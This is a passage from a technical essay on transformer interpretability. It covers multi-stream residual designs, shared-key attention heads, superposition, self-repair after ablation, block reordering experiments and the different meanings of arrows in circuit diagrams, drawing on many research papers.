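This measure counts only weights, but a stream with a small weight and a long vector could still supply much of a layer's input, so the interventions are better evidence. Zhao and colleagues changed the weights in the trained model without retraining it, then measured perplexity on web text and the average score on six benchmarks. When they removed the smallest read or write weights, they enlarged the others to keep the total the same.

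| Change | Rise in perplexity | Change in average score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the three largest read weights | 2.4% | −0.4 |
| Keep the three largest write weights | 2.7% | −0.1 |
| Keep the two largest read weights | 12.1% | −2.9 |
| Keep the two largest write weights | 14.0% | −6.6 |
| No mixing in blocks 22–42 | 1.9% | 0.0 |
| No mixing in blocks 0–21 | 41.4% | not reported |
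| No mixing anywhere | 42.3% | −3.3 |
| Average mixing weights in blocks 0–21 | 0.2% | −0.3 |

A typical layer can therefore work without its least-used stream. But cutting every layer to two streams, the average "effective" number, lowered performance by 6.6 points. Nearly all of that drop came from one mathematics test, where the score fell from 96% to 58%. The least-used stream differs from layer to layer, so this evidence doesn't support deleting any one stream from the whole network.

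The mixing results suggest that the second half of this model could be drawn almost accurately as four parallel lines without crossings. In the first half the crossings matter, but they can have fixed weights, since replacing each token's mixing weights with that layer's average hardly changed perplexity. From the off-diagonal weights implied by the reported averages, I estimate that a stream takes about 9% of its content from the others at each early mixing step and about 2% at each late one.

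These interventions show what the trained model depends on, but they don't show what every model of this kind needs. A network trained without early mixing might have learned to do without it.

### Smaller multi-stream models

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter mHC model with four streams and tested whether one stream could replace another. They first ran the model normally and saved the streams' contents and all the mixing weights. They then ran it again with the saved weights, set two streams to zero at one layer, and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved (the KL divergence). Finally, they restored one of the two streams and calculated what share of the divergence disappeared. The table gives the average share over all layers.

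| Stream left at zero | Stream 0 restored | Stream 1 restored | Stream 2 restored | Stream 3 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 59% | 75% | 66% |
| 1 | 84% | – | 81% | 82% |
| 2 | 81% | 58% | – | 72% |
| 3 | 71% | 67% | 73% | – |

Stream 1 seems to matter least. Restoring it helped less than restoring any other stream, and when only stream 1 was left at zero, the model recovered more than 80% of the loss. Streams with similar contents aren't necessarily interchangeable. Streams 1 and 3 often held similar contents by a standard measure, but restoring stream 3 recovered 16 percentage points more than restoring stream 1.

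Peng and colleagues also concluded that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, since each recovered at least 75% when the other stayed at zero, but this is not a clear sign of redundancy. For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the error. If two streams contributed equally and neither could replace the other, restoring one could halve the error and remove 75% of the divergence. This is only a rough comparison, because zeroing a whole stream is not a small error. The model was also weak, answering only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly.

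Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found a more extreme pattern in models with 120 million and 360 million parameters. The signal and the interpretable features were concentrated in one dominant stream, and mixing between streams often stayed close to the identity after an early stage. Such a model behaves much like one with a single stream, even if its diagram shows several. The design doesn't favour any particular stream, since renumbering the streams leaves the model unchanged. Making the streams different at the start of training reduced the dominance and improved performance.

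### Why do the findings differ?

The studies agree more about mixing than about dominance. Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, also found mixing matrices close to the identity in a 750-million-parameter mHC model, and attributed this to the constraint. The matrix in the example above, with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), shrinks the difference between the two streams by 20%. Ten such steps would leave about 11% of it. Exchanging information between streams this way also makes them more alike, so training may result in hardly any mixing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still mixes its streams usefully under the constraint, at least in early blocks.

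This seems to conflict with an experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which learned mixing alone provided 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss from hyper-connections. But the experiment used unconstrained mixing, with equal read weights and equal write weights. A doubly stochastic matrix would have no effect there, because the streams start as copies and would remain copies. The benefit must have come partly from rescaling the streams, which mHC rules out.

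Whether one stream dominates could depend on size, training or starting values. DeepSeek-V4-Flash trained on more than 32 trillion tokens and is hundreds of times larger than the other models. The studies also measured importance differently, using routing weights, the location of features or the damage from zeroing a stream. Nobody in these studies trained the same design at several sizes and applied the same tests, so we can't attribute the difference to scale.

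How training objectives are assigned to streams also affects whether the streams differ. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) added mHC to a trained text encoder and trained it on two objectives, finding relevant documents by exact words and finding them by meaning. The streams stayed very similar when both objectives used all of them, but when each objective had its own streams, they diverged in the final layers and retrieval improved. The improvement remained with mixing between streams switched off, so it came from how layers read from and wrote to the streams.

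In *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) likewise added streams to OLMo 2 and kept its original weights fixed. Some mixing matrices drifted towards the identity, and holding all of them at the identity lowered the test loss from 1.35 to 1.33 with four streams and from 1.32 to 1.27 with sixteen. The original layers had learned to work with one stream, so this is weak evidence about models that have several from the start.

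### Attention Residuals

In a plain sum, a late layer can't pick out what layer 3 added, as *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, a report from the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot, replaced the sum with a weighted average that each layer calculates for itself. If v_0 is the token's embedding and v_i is the output of layer i, the input to layer l is

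a_l = Σ_{i < l} α_{l,i} v_i

α_{l,i} = softmax_i( q_lᵀ RMSNorm(v_i) )

The vector q_l is a learned part of layer l and is the same for every token. The weights still vary between tokens because the earlier outputs do. This is attention over depth, so it moves no information between token positions. If a layer gives three earlier outputs scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. An ordinary residual stream would give each a weight of 1.

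This design has no shared line. A correct diagram would keep every output separate and draw an arrow from each one to every later layer. A layer can ignore an earlier output by giving it a weight near zero. This doesn't delete the output, so other layers can still read it in full.

Keeping every output takes a lot of memory, so large models use a block version. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes this version, which groups layers and adds up the outputs within each group. A layer then selects from the embedding, the sums from completed groups and the partial sum of its own group. The one-line drawing with plus signs is therefore accurate only within a group.

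Chen and colleagues tested the design in a model with 48 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The design improved results on every task they evaluated and made layer outputs more even in size across depth.

*Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) reported worse results for Attention Residuals, which had a perplexity of 18.6 in a 7.6-billion-parameter test, compared with 17.4 for an ordinary network. This result may not apply to the original design, because Luo and colleagues wrote their own version, in which layers select from running totals rather than separate outputs. Neighbouring totals are very similar, which makes it hard to select between them. When Luo and colleagues used the changes between totals instead, and added the selected changes to an ordinary stream, perplexity fell to 16.0. The label on an arrow "from layer 3" therefore needs to show whether the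 arrow carries what layer 3 added or the running total up to that point.

### The Dual-Stream Transformer

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream in two to make the network easier to interpret. Attention layers write only to a "token stream", which starts as the embedding. MLP layers write only to a "context stream", which starts at zero.

That split alone doesn't change the model, because we can add up the attention outputs and the MLP outputs separately in any pre-norm transformer, and the result is exactly equivalent if every layer reads the sum of the two totals. The Dual-Stream Transformer differs because its attention values come from the token stream alone, while queries, keys and MLP inputs still come from both streams. MLP outputs can therefore affect which positions a head attends to, but the head can't copy them directly to another position.

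In tests on models with about 29 million parameters, the split raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67. Further restrictions on how heads share information raised the loss by between 2.5% and 8%. Removing the token stream from a trained model raised its loss by 36%, while removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. This is weak evidence that the streams have separate functions, although Kerce and Fox take it as confirmation. Removing the token stream also removes the embeddings, and a network without information about which words are in its input will do badly whatever its layers do.

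### Which released models use these designs?

Raschka, in *Attention Residuals* (an article with the same title as the Kimi report), notes that the published 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear model uses ordinary addition. The model is easy to misclassify because a separate experiment with Attention Residuals used the same architecture. Kimi K3 does use Attention Residuals. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, report that it has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) examined K3's stored weights and found 93 blocks in eight groups, so a layer chooses among at most nine vectors.

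Zhao and colleagues list two more designs with four streams, from Tencent and Alibaba.

| Model | What passes from layer to layer for each token |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, Llama 2, OLMo 2, Kimi Linear | One vector |
| GPT-J, PaLM | One vector, which attention and MLP layers read in parallel |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Four vectors with learned mixing |
| Hy4-preview (Tencent) | Four vectors without mixing |
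| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | Four vectors with gates that depend on the input |
| Kimi K3 | The embedding, one sum per completed group and a partial sum |

Developers haven't settled on a replacement for the single stream. González-Martínez and colleagues propose another design, which keeps the ordinary stream and adds a separate memory that each layer can query. Models with this design had lower perplexity than ordinary, mHC and Attention Residuals models at 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

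### What has to change in interpretability methods?

Peng and colleagues note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. Methods that work inside a layer need the least change. An attention layer in an mHC network still reads and writes one vector per token, so researchers can inspect attention weights or patch a head's output as before.

The logit lens needs a rule for combining the streams. The LessWrong post *mHC interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks* applied the lens to individual streams and to sums of them. The closest equivalent of the usual method is to combine all the streams the way the network does before the unembedding. A single stream may show something useful, but the network never makes a prediction from one stream alone.

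To steer a model with several residual streams, we have to choose which streams to add the steering vector to. If we add the same vector to all of them, doubly stochastic mixing leaves it unchanged, and a later layer receives it multiplied by the sum of that layer's read weights. If we add it to only one stream, its effect depends on which layers read that stream. In both cases, adding the vector can also change the read, write and mixing weights.

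Patching has the same complication. Replacing one stream and leaving the others creates a combination that might never occur in normal use. Researchers also have to say whether they recalculated the weights afterwards or held them fixed, as Peng and colleagues did. Holding them fixed isolates the effect of the stream's contents but misses any effect on routing, much as using recorded attention weights missed the earlier head's role in the induction example. Direct logit attribution needs these weights too, because each component's contribution has its own multiplier.

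With Attention Residuals, a simple ablation can be misleading. In the example with scores of 2, 0 and 0, suppose we replace the first result with zeros. Its score becomes 0, so all three weights become 0.33. The layer now receives the other two results at about three times their previous strength, although we didn't change them. To measure only the direct effect of the first result, we would have to hold the weights at 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

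## Are attention heads and MLP layers separate working parts?

Drawing an attention head or an MLP layer as a box can suggest that it computes its output independently of its neighbours, has its own weights, has one function, and could be removed without changing how the rest of the network works.

The heads within a layer are exactly separate computations because their outputs add up, except in designs such as Magneto and Peri-LN. The design also determines whether heads have separate weights. Only experiments can show whether a component has one function and what removing it does, because both depend on what the network learned.

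### Heads that share keys and values

In the 2017 transformer, each head has its own matrices for queries, keys, values and output. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Llama 3 8B, for instance, has 32 heads per layer but eight pairs of key and value matrices, so four heads share each pair.

Sharing keys and values between heads saves memory. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. With 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and vectors of length 128, separate keys and values for each head would take 32 × 32 × 2 × 128 = 262,144 numbers per token. Sharing cuts this to 65,536.

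In the notation used earlier, head h in such a group has

W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)ᵀ W_K

W_OV^h = W_O^h W_V

and only the matrices marked h differ within the group. The four heads can attend to different positions and write to different directions of the residual stream. But they compare their queries with the same keys, and they all read the same 128 directions of the stream to get their values. Zeroing one head's output still affects only that head, whereas editing W_V or patching a value vector changes all four. A drawing of 32 separate boxes gives no warning of this.

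Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced the method in *GQA* (2023). They took trained models with separate keys and values for each head, averaged the key and value matrices within each group of heads, and continued training for 5% of the original amount. The converted models nearly matched the originals in quality and ran much faster. The separate matrices were therefore mostly dispensable, at least after the other weights had adjusted.

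Whole layers can share weights too. In ALBERT, a 2019 variant of the text encoder BERT, every block uses the same weights, so reading "N x" as a loop would be correct. A single MLP box can also stand for many smaller MLPs, as in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router picks a few of them for each token.

### Does each head have one function?

Several heads can share a function because their outputs are added together. Suppose the network must add (4, 0) to the stream. One head could write all of it, or one could write (3, 1) and another (1, −1). Someone who studied only the head that writes (3, 1) would think it was there partly to change the second entry, although the other head cancels that change. A single head can also have several unrelated functions, especially if the network rarely uses them at the same time.

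Researchers call this attention head superposition, by analogy with features that share the directions of the residual stream. Some reserve the term for layers that perform more computations than they have heads.

A shortage of heads can cause one head to work on several tasks. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trained small attention networks on two prediction tasks at once. With four heads, each task got its own pair. With three, all the heads worked on both tasks, and one of them contributed to the first task with a negative sign and to the second with a positive sign, so no single label would describe it.

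The evidence from language models is more mixed. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) rewrote each attention output as a sum of a few learned directions, or features. One feature was active in questions beginning with "Which". Three heads in the same layer each explained more than 10% of its variance, so the feature did not belong to a single head. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced an attention layer with a larger set of simpler learned units. Most of these units were each in a single original head, but about 25% were spread over several.

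*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that heads in one layer can depend on each other's imperfections. Each head put only about 0.8 of its attention on the correct token, but sharpening one head's attention while leaving the others alone often made the network perform worse. This suggests that the imperfect attention wasn't simply a failure to learn the task fully, and the study presents it as preliminary evidence of superposition. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) had earlier taken the existence of several induction heads and several name-copying heads as a hint of superposition, but left finding a real example to future work.

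MLP layers are further from having one function each. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models. They set each circuit's components to zero and measured accuracy. When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. When the components were individual MLP neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

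The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. This doesn't prove that the shared layers do the same thing in every task, since zeroing an MLP layer silences thousands of neurons and would probably harm performance on most tasks. But individual neurons aren't a simple replacement for whole components, because the neuron circuits were specific to a task but changed from prompt to prompt. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 88.6% for whole components.

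### Looking for parts without assuming boxes

Parameter decomposition methods divide up a network's weights without assuming that a mechanism fits inside one head, neuron or layer. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version. It is designed to find pieces that add up to the original weights, where each piece is as simple as possible and any one input needs as few of them as possible.

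A matrix that leaves a two-entry vector unchanged can be split in more than one way. One split has a piece that copies the first entry and a piece that copies the second. For the input (3, 0), only the first piece matters. Another split has a piece that replaces both entries with their average and a piece that restores the difference. For (3, 0), these give (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), so we need both. If one entry is zero in every input the network receives, the first split is better because it needs only one piece for each input. The right split therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

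In the first version, every piece was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of compute. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains how a successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), made it more practical. Each piece is now part of a single matrix, where it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. An added network learns to estimate which pieces are necessary for a given input. Training switches off random amounts of the pieces estimated to be unnecessary and checks that the output stays the same.

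In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made the check stricter by also searching for the combinations of removals that do the most damage. They applied the stricter version to a language model with 67 million parameters and four blocks, each with six heads. The model used about 10,000 pieces in total and needed an average of 205 for each token.

None of the query or key pieces examined in the second block lay entirely within one head. The usual test identifies a single head in that block as the model's "previous token head", though other heads also attend to the previous token. In one example, the decomposition yielded a query piece and a key piece that together favour recent tokens. Both had their largest weights in the previous token head, but also had substantial weights in others. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens,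 whereas removing other query pieces had little effect. Removing the pair's joint contribution to the attention scores eliminated this attention in every head that had shown it.

This is good evidence that the function crosses head boundaries, but the method also favors such results. It penalizes each additional piece but adds no penalty when a piece spans several heads. If two heads use the same direction of the stream on the same tokens, one shared piece therefore has a lower penalty than two separate ones. Finding pieces that span heads doesn't rule out a description in which each head has its own version of a common mechanism.

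The decomposition is also only approximate. The original model had a loss of 2.71, but using only the pieces classified as necessary for each token raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. A long enough search also found ways to destroy the output by removing only pieces that the method had classified as unimportant.

### What happens when a component is removed?

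If attention heads and MLP layers were independent, removing one would make the model's output lose exactly what that component had added. The output often loses less, because later components change their own outputs and make up part of the difference. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers compensate when an attention layer is disrupted. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer before and after. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer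 had been adding 2 to the logit, removing that contribution would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

The compensation came from two sources. A later attention layer sometimes added more to the answer than before, and late MLP layers that had been suppressing the top answer suppressed it less once it had less support. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout during training might cause such backup behaviour, because it forces a network to cope with missing values, but this model was trained without dropout.

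Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads. They ran several models on ordinary text, most of them on a million tokens, and for each head focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They measured self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the correct token's logit and the change expected from the head's direct effect alone. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

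Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, meaning that other components compensated when the head was removed. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the removal. The last MLP layer contained neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less when the head is gone. A few neurons could account for much of the repair on a given token, but which neurons did so depended on the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

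Some of the repair came from a smaller normalization divisor, not from any component, as in the earlier example of a head whose removal barely changes a logit of 20. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. In a diagram that leaves out normalization, this part of the repair looks like a response from other components.

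### Backups and counterweights

The "Mary" task shows how much a one-at-a-time test can miss. GPT-2 small's logit for the correct name is on average 2.57 higher than for the wrong one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main name-copying heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

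To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablated every other head twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below chance. The response depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the network is disturbed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about an image model that is only partly a transformer.

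Words such as "repair" and "backup" suggest that these components detect a failure and switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their normal value (λ = 1), through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0), to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They found that the contribution E of a later component to the right answer roughly followed a straight line:

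E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope reliably differed from zero for 68 of 81 later components and was negative for 52 of those. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components "counterweights" because they work against the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

A component that switched on at some threshold would give a flat line followed by a rise. A straight line means its response was proportional all along. A proportional component can still look like a backup. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, it contributes 0 in the normal network and 0.5 once the signal is neutral, so it seems idle until someone intervenes. Gong and colleagues' dormant heads could be of this kind.

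In the "Mary" circuit, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. This fits *Copy Suppression* (2023), which traced 39% of the self-repair in that task to two heads that normally reduce the logit of the name being copied. But the main experiment used one kind of question, and the researchers chose the later components for their links to words such as "true" and "wrong". They also measured contributions differently from Rushing and Nanda, and found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. The straight-line account is well supported for this task but may not explain the much noisier behaviour on ordinary text.

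### Skipping and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues removed single modules from image networks, and the networks kept working, which we would not expect from a diagram of stacked layers. We can also remove most of the middle blocks of a language model individually, and even swap the order of some, but the first block is essential.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single blocks or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models without retraining. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. Swapping two middle blocks did less harm than deleting one, so a block still makes much of its contribution when the order changes. Deleting or moving the first block ruined the models' predictions. Lad and colleagues regard the first block as an extension of the embedding, which all later blocks rely on.

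Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, altered many blocks at once, mainly in Llama 2 and BERT. Their tests on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 blocks, separate several things that a stack of identical boxes might mean:

| Change to the middle blocks | Result |
|---|---|
| Skip them | Performance fell gradually as more blocks were skipped |
| Run them in reverse order | Better than skipping them |
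| Run them in random order | Better than reverse order |
| Run them all on the same input and average the results | Better than skipping them, except on maths problems |
| Replace them all with copies of the centre block | Worst of all, soon no better than guessing |

The middle blocks can use vectors from blocks that normally come much earlier or later, so they seem to represent information in a similar way. But they don't all perform the same computation, since replacing them with copies of one block didn't work. Order matters more for some tasks than others. Maths and reasoning scores fell fastest under most of the changes, as we would expect if later blocks use intermediate results from earlier ones.

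*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found boundaries between groups of blocks among the 36 in Qwen3 8B. Accuracy collapsed when a skipped or repeated run of blocks crossed block 6, but skipping blocks after block 25 did little harm. Running blocks 18 to 22 twice improved accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions, though this was the best of the runs tried, so the gain may be exaggerated. The improvement is consistent with the failure with copies of the centre block, because here every original block still ran.

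Together, these experiments support a diagram with a few broad stages better than one with a separate stage for each block. Lad and colleagues propose four stages. The first combines nearby tokens into words and names, the second builds features, the third turns those features into candidate predictions, and the fourth sharpens the final choice. The researchers describe the stages as tentative and the boundaries between them as fuzzy.

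Neighbouring blocks aren't independent either. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what blocks add to the stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, without removing anything. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a block's addition tended to point partly against the previous block's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two additions are equally long, the second cancels 20% of the first. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later. When the researchers changed the strength of one block's contribution, the next block adjusted its correction to match.

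That weakens the idea that whatever a block writes stays in the stream until it interferes. It may also help explain why skipping a block does so little damage, since its correction would shrink too. But robustness must have other causes as well, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, which was more robust than Pythia in Lad and colleagues' tests.

### The same argument in psychology

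Psychologists disagreed about the same assumption long before transformers existed. Cognitive neuropsychologists draw the mind as boxes joined by arrows and test these diagrams by studying people with brain damage. If one patient can no longer recognize faces but can still read, and another can no longer read but can still recognize faces, they infer that separate boxes support the two abilities.

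In *Neuropsychological Inference with an Interactive Brain* (1994), Martha Farah pointed out that inferences from brain damage usually assume locality, meaning that the undamaged parts keep working as they did before. Farah argued that this assumption is probably false in general, because the parts of the brain interact so much that damage to one changes what the others do.

One of Farah's examples concerned patients who had lost much more knowledge about living things than about objects such as tools. If damage has only local effects, this suggests a separate store for living things. *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (Farah and McClelland, 1991) had described a small neural network with no such store. The network had only visual and functional units, and its knowledge of living things relied mostly on the visual ones. Damaging the visual units mainly impaired knowledge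 of living things. Even knowledge of what living things do was impaired, because the intact functional units had relied on support from the visual ones. Anyone who assumed that damage has only local effects would have wrongly inferred that the network had a separate store for living things.

Critics questioned both the example and the conclusion. Caramazza and Shelton, in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain* (1998), argued that knowledge of living things seemed to depend on visual knowledge largely because of how the earlier study had told people to identify functional features. They also described a patient who had lost both visual and other knowledge, but only about animals, which fits a separate system better. Coltheart, in *Assumptions and Methods in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (2001), defended a related working assumption, that damage can remove boxes and arrows but can't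 add new ones. In his view, researchers should keep the assumption as long as it leads to theories that fit the evidence from patients.

The transformer evidence helps to separate two claims about locality: that removing a component leaves the other components' functions unchanged, and that it leaves their outputs unchanged. The first claim is exactly true, because ablation doesn't alter the other components' weights, so each still computes the same function of its input. Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights illustrate this. The second claim is often false, because ablation changes the other components' inputs and therefore their outputs. Farah's criticism applies to anyone who infers a head's role from the total effect of removing it. Unlike neuropsychologists, interpretability researchers can hold every other component at its normal output and measure the direct effect. They can also repeat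 the removal as often as they like. In a brain, the surviving parts may relearn, so even their functions may change.

### When are boxes a fair approximation?

A diagram can usefully show parts as separate even when they interact. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with well-insulated outer walls, less insulated rooms, and cubicles with thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly within a cubicle, more slowly within a room and slowest across the building. We can treat each room separately over a few minutes, but over a day we also need to know the average temperature of the other rooms.

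A transformer has no exact counterpart to minutes and days, but by the same reasoning, a box is a fair approximation if other components matter little for the question at hand, or if a few numbers summarize their influence. The normalization divisor is one such number, because it reflects the combined size of everything in the stream. The narrow channels that Merullo and colleagues found between heads are another example. McGrath and colleagues found that removing an attention layer usually changed the direct effects of only a few later layers, which suggests fairly loose coupling.

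We can test whether proposed boxes are separate by removing the components one at a time and then together. If removing one head lowers performance by 1, removing another lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by about 3, separate boxes are reasonable for that task. In the "Mary" circuit, removing the main heads and their backups together lowered performance by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects, so a single box around them would be a better guide to what happens when some of them fail. The answer can differ between tasks, since the same heads may interact on some prompts and not on others.

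Induction heads, which continue text that has appeared before, are the best evidence for treating single heads as parts. Researchers can test for them with repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can't predict from meaning or grammar. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that these heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models took away much of that ability, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

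Induction heads also do fairly well on the other tests. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* treats them as an exception to superposition, since a single head mostly implements each one's function. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that later components don't seem to compensate when an induction head or a previous-token head is removed.

However, one head is rarely the whole mechanism. In Wang's experiment on GPT-2 small, removing the induction heads did much less damage than removing the larger group they belonged to. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, attention to the previous token, which induction depends on, was spread over several heads. A diagram of induction in that model could use a single box for the head that finds and copies the repeated token, but would need a box spanning several heads for the previous-token step.

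## What can an arrow in a transformer diagram mean?

An arrow from component A to component B can mean that data can pass from A to B, that the weights connect A's output strongly to B's input, that changing A changes B, or that A contributes a certain amount to B on one input. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false. But the arrows usually look alike, and people tend to read any arrow to mean that one part acts on another, so readers can easily mistake a weak claim for a strong one.

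### Four meanings

| Meaning | Formal condition | Typical figure |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow | B = f(A, …): A's output is among the values from which the network computes B | Architecture diagram |
| Weight connection | ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖) is large, where A writes with the matrix W and B reads with R | Composition diagram |
| Effect | B(a′) ≠ B(a): replacing A's value a with a′ changes B, or changes the final output | Circuit graph found by patching |
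| Contribution | a · w is large, where w is the change in B's input per unit of A while other parts stay fixed | Attribution graph |

The arrows in the 2017 transformer diagram show data flow, and they would be just as accurate if every weight in the network were random. The connections in Elhage and colleagues' composition diagram of a two-layer network depend on the trained weights but not on any text. The "Mary" circuit of Wang and colleagues is based on measured effects, which depend on the prompts and on the replacement values. Attribution graphs, from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), show contributions on a single prompt.

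### An example in which they disagree

Suppose B is a neuron that receives a from component A and c from component C, and computes

B = max(0, 2a − 3c)

On some input, a = 1 and c = 1. The sum inside the brackets is −1, so B is 0. Whether to draw an arrow from A to B depends on the question:

| Question | Answer | Arrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Does B's formula contain a? | Yes | Yes |
| What is the weight from A to B? | 2 | Yes |
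| What happens to B if we set a to 0? | It stays at 0 | No |
| What happens to B if we patch a to 2? | It rises to 1 | Yes |
| What is the gradient of B times a? | 0 × 1 = 0 | No |
| What does a add to the sum in the brackets? | 2 × 1 = 2 | Yes |

All of these answers are correct. The two interventions give different results because an effect depends on the replacement value as well as on the network. The last two rows are both reasonable measures of contribution, but one applies to B's output and the other to its input. Readers couldn't tell which of these answers was meant from a caption that said only "A influences B".

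### Direct and total effects

The earlier two-layer example separated a component's direct effect, with all other routes held fixed, from its total effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, made this distinction precise for causal models of any kind. Let x* be A's usual value and x its new one, let Y be the outcome, and let Z(x) be the values that the components in between take when A has the value x. Then

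total effect = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

The natural direct effect changes A but keeps the intermediate components where they were. The natural indirect effect does the opposite.

Natural direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. Treatment leads to recovery, so if we count recovery as 1, the total effect is 1. If we give the drug but withhold the aspirin, as would happen without treatment, the patient doesn't recover, so the natural direct effect is 0. If aspirin alone does nothing, giving it without the drug doesn't help either, so the natural indirect effect is also 0.

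Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter chooses the level of aspirin. This effect is 0 with no aspirin and 1 with enough aspirin. The choice wouldn't matter in a linear system, but it can in a neural network, so a claim about a "direct effect" is incomplete without the values at which the other parts were held. Measuring a natural direct effect in a patient would mean observing the same person both treated and untreated, which is rarely possible, but we can run a network on the same input as often as we like.

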